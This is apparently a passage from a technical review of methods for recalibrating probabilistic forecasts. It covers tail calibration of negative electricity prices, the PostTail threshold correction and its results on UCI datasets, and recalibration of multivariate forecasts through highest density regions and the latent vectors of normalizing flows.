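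| Correction | CRPS, euros per MWh | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | Forecast frequency of negative prices ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.061 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary map | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.064 | 0.97 |
| Density estimation | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.129 | 1.14 |
| Separate maps | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 1.05 |
| Separate maps, then ordinary map | 2.71 | 0.0010 | 0.008 | 1.04 |

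The uncorrected forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated over all prices, so the ordinary map had little to correct. They predicted the frequency of negative prices fairly well but overestimated their severity. Separate maps removed most of that error. The remaining error of 0.005 is about what chance alone would produce. A perfect forecaster has an expected error of 0.0055 on 300 independent cases, roughly the number of negative prices in 2020.

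The CRPS rose by 2%, which Wessel and Allen consider acceptable in exchange for reliable forecasts of negative prices. They do not report a score for negative prices alone, so it is unclear whether those forecasts also became more accurate. Negative prices were also scarce. At a rate of 1.9%, a 182-day window contains about 83, many from neighboring hours.

### Correcting a single threshold

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* addresses the narrower case of users who care about one limit, such as the capacity of a power line. Its method, PostTail, fits two maps on held-out cases. The occurrence map has three parameters and converts the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold into the observed frequency, as Platt scaling does for classifiers. The severity map is a weighted average of the empirical CDF of the conditional PIT values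 (weight 0.9) and the identity (weight 0.1), which is included to limit overfitting. Below the threshold, PostTail changes the forecast's total probability but keeps its shape.

One simulation combines two equally common kinds of forecast, one that correctly gives a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold and one that correctly gives a 10% chance. When an extreme occurs, the 20% forecasts overstate its severity and the 10% forecasts understate it. These errors cancel in the pooled PIT values, which are exactly uniform, but only 37% of the extremes fall below the median of the forecast's tail. The tail error was 6.5 percentage points with the ordinary map and 3.6 with PostTail.

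The experiments on real data used eight UCI datasets, with the threshold set at the 90% quantile of the training outcomes. The table shows the average tail error, in percentage points, for the same network trained in three ways.

| Training | Uncorrected | Ordinary map | PostTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 17.4 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| CRPS plus CRPS above the threshold | 16.6 | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| CRPS plus tail error penalty | 15.0 | 16.1 | 13.4 |

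PostTail beat the ordinary map in 80 of 120 paired comparisons, although the ordinary map gave better overall calibration. With the tail error penalty, PostTail also worsened the CRPS slightly.

Much of the remaining error is probably noise. The yacht data had only two or three extremes in each test set, and with three, even a perfect forecaster's conditional PIT values lie about 18 points from the diagonal on average. The evidence is clearer on the larger datasets, where PostTail won all 15 comparisons on the naval data (about 100 test extremes) and 14 of 15 on the protein data (more than 400).

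The correction can do harm when the calibration set contains few extremes. In a simulation with already calibrated forecasts and about five calibration extremes, applying both fitted maps at full weight raised the tail error by 26 points. Giving the fitted maps a weight of m/(m + 50), where m is the number of extremes, and the identity map the remaining weight cut the increase to less than one point.

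The two methods treat the tail's shape in the same way. PostTail corrects each stated probability of an extreme separately, so it can raise a stated 3% and lower a stated 30%, or the reverse. Wessel and Allen use one constant per range, which matches only the average frequency, but they also correct the shape of the forecast outside the tail. Neither paper tests the other's method. Each method learns one severity map from all extremes together and applies it to every forecast, whereas a diagnostic transport map varies by forecast. Neither method has data beyond the highest conditional PIT value in the calibration set.

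### Several outcomes at once

A forecast can also give a joint distribution for several numbers, such as the wind at two sites. The joint CDF evaluated at the outcome is no longer uniform, even for a perfect forecast. If two outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their joint CDF is y₁y₂, which is below 0.5 about 85% of the time.

Recalibrating each outcome separately corrects the individual distributions but not the dependence between them. If a forecaster treats two neighboring wind farms as independent, each farm's PIT values can be uniform while the forecast badly understates the chance of low wind at both. Diebold and colleagues avoided this problem in the 1990s by forecasting one currency and then the other given the first. Recent methods reduce each joint forecast and outcome to a single number, whose PIT value should be uniform, and fit a recalibration map to those PIT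 values.

Youngseog Chung, Ian Char and Jeff Schneider proposed in 2024 to recalibrate forecasts using the forecast density at the outcome. A forecast's 90% highest density region is the smallest region to which it gives 90% probability. The PIT value is then the probability of the smallest highest density region that contains the outcome. If the 90% regions contained only 70% of past outcomes, the method draws many samples from the next forecast and resamples them so that 70% lie inside its 90% region and 30% outside. Dheur and Ben Taieb point out that this produces a set of samples, some of them duplicates, and no formula for the density. The method also needs many initial samples for each forecast.

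### Recalibrating the latent variable

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025) use a normalizing flow, a generative model that draws a random vector, called the latent vector, from a standard normal distribution and turns it into an outcome with a reversible function. Running the function backward on an observed outcome gives the latent vector that would have produced it. If the model is right, these vectors follow a standard normal distribution, so their lengths follow a chi distribution.

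The correction compares the two distributions of length. If G is the chi CDF and L the CDF of the latent lengths in the calibration set, a new latent vector of length ℓ keeps its direction but gets the length

r(ℓ) = L⁻¹(G(ℓ)).

With two outcomes, for example, a circle of radius 2.15 should contain 90% of latent vectors. If the observed vectors are 1.5 times too long, the circle contains 64% of them. The correction stretches every new vector by 1.5, which enlarges the 90% circle to a radius of 3.22. Because the stretching is reversible, the corrected forecast has an explicit density and a log score. With a single outcome and a uniform latent variable, the method reduces to the ordinary recalibration map.

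Dheur and Ben Taieb tested the correction on 29 tabular datasets with 2 to 16 outcomes and between 103 and 50,000 cases. The average gap between the CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal reached 0.3 for some uncorrected models, and the correction reduced it consistently. The log score improved on most datasets, but the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several outcomes, barely changed. The correction also improved the coverage of highest density regions on most datasets, often by as much as the method designed for those regions.

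Recalibrating the model of animal faces cut its calibration gap from 0.47 to 0.009 but improved its log score only from 5.477 to 5.465 bits per output. This contrast arises partly because each image has 196,608 outputs. A standard normal vector in that many dimensions has a length of about 443, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Vectors just 0.5% too long would typically lie outside the 99.9% region, so a small error in scale is enough to push the calibration gap close to its maximum of 0.5. The log score improved more, from 4.735 to 4.344 bits per output, on test images without the random noise that the developers had added in training, where the map was correcting a known mismatch between training and test data.

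A map that corrects the lengths of latent vectors cannot correct their directions. If every vector had the right length but pointed to the same side, the PIT values would be uniform and the forecasts would still be wrong. Wessel and Allen describe a method by Kock and colleagues (2026) that keeps more information about direction. It estimates how the whole vector of PIT values, one for each outcome, is distributed among cases with similar inputs, then converts draws from that distribution into outcomes. Like the local maps for single outcomes, it needs enough similar cases.

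Little research has addressed joint extremes, such as a storm surge and heavy rain on the same night. Wessel and colleagues note that researchers have studied calibration much less for several outcomes at once than for a single outcome, which makes it difficult even to define tail calibration for joint outcomes.
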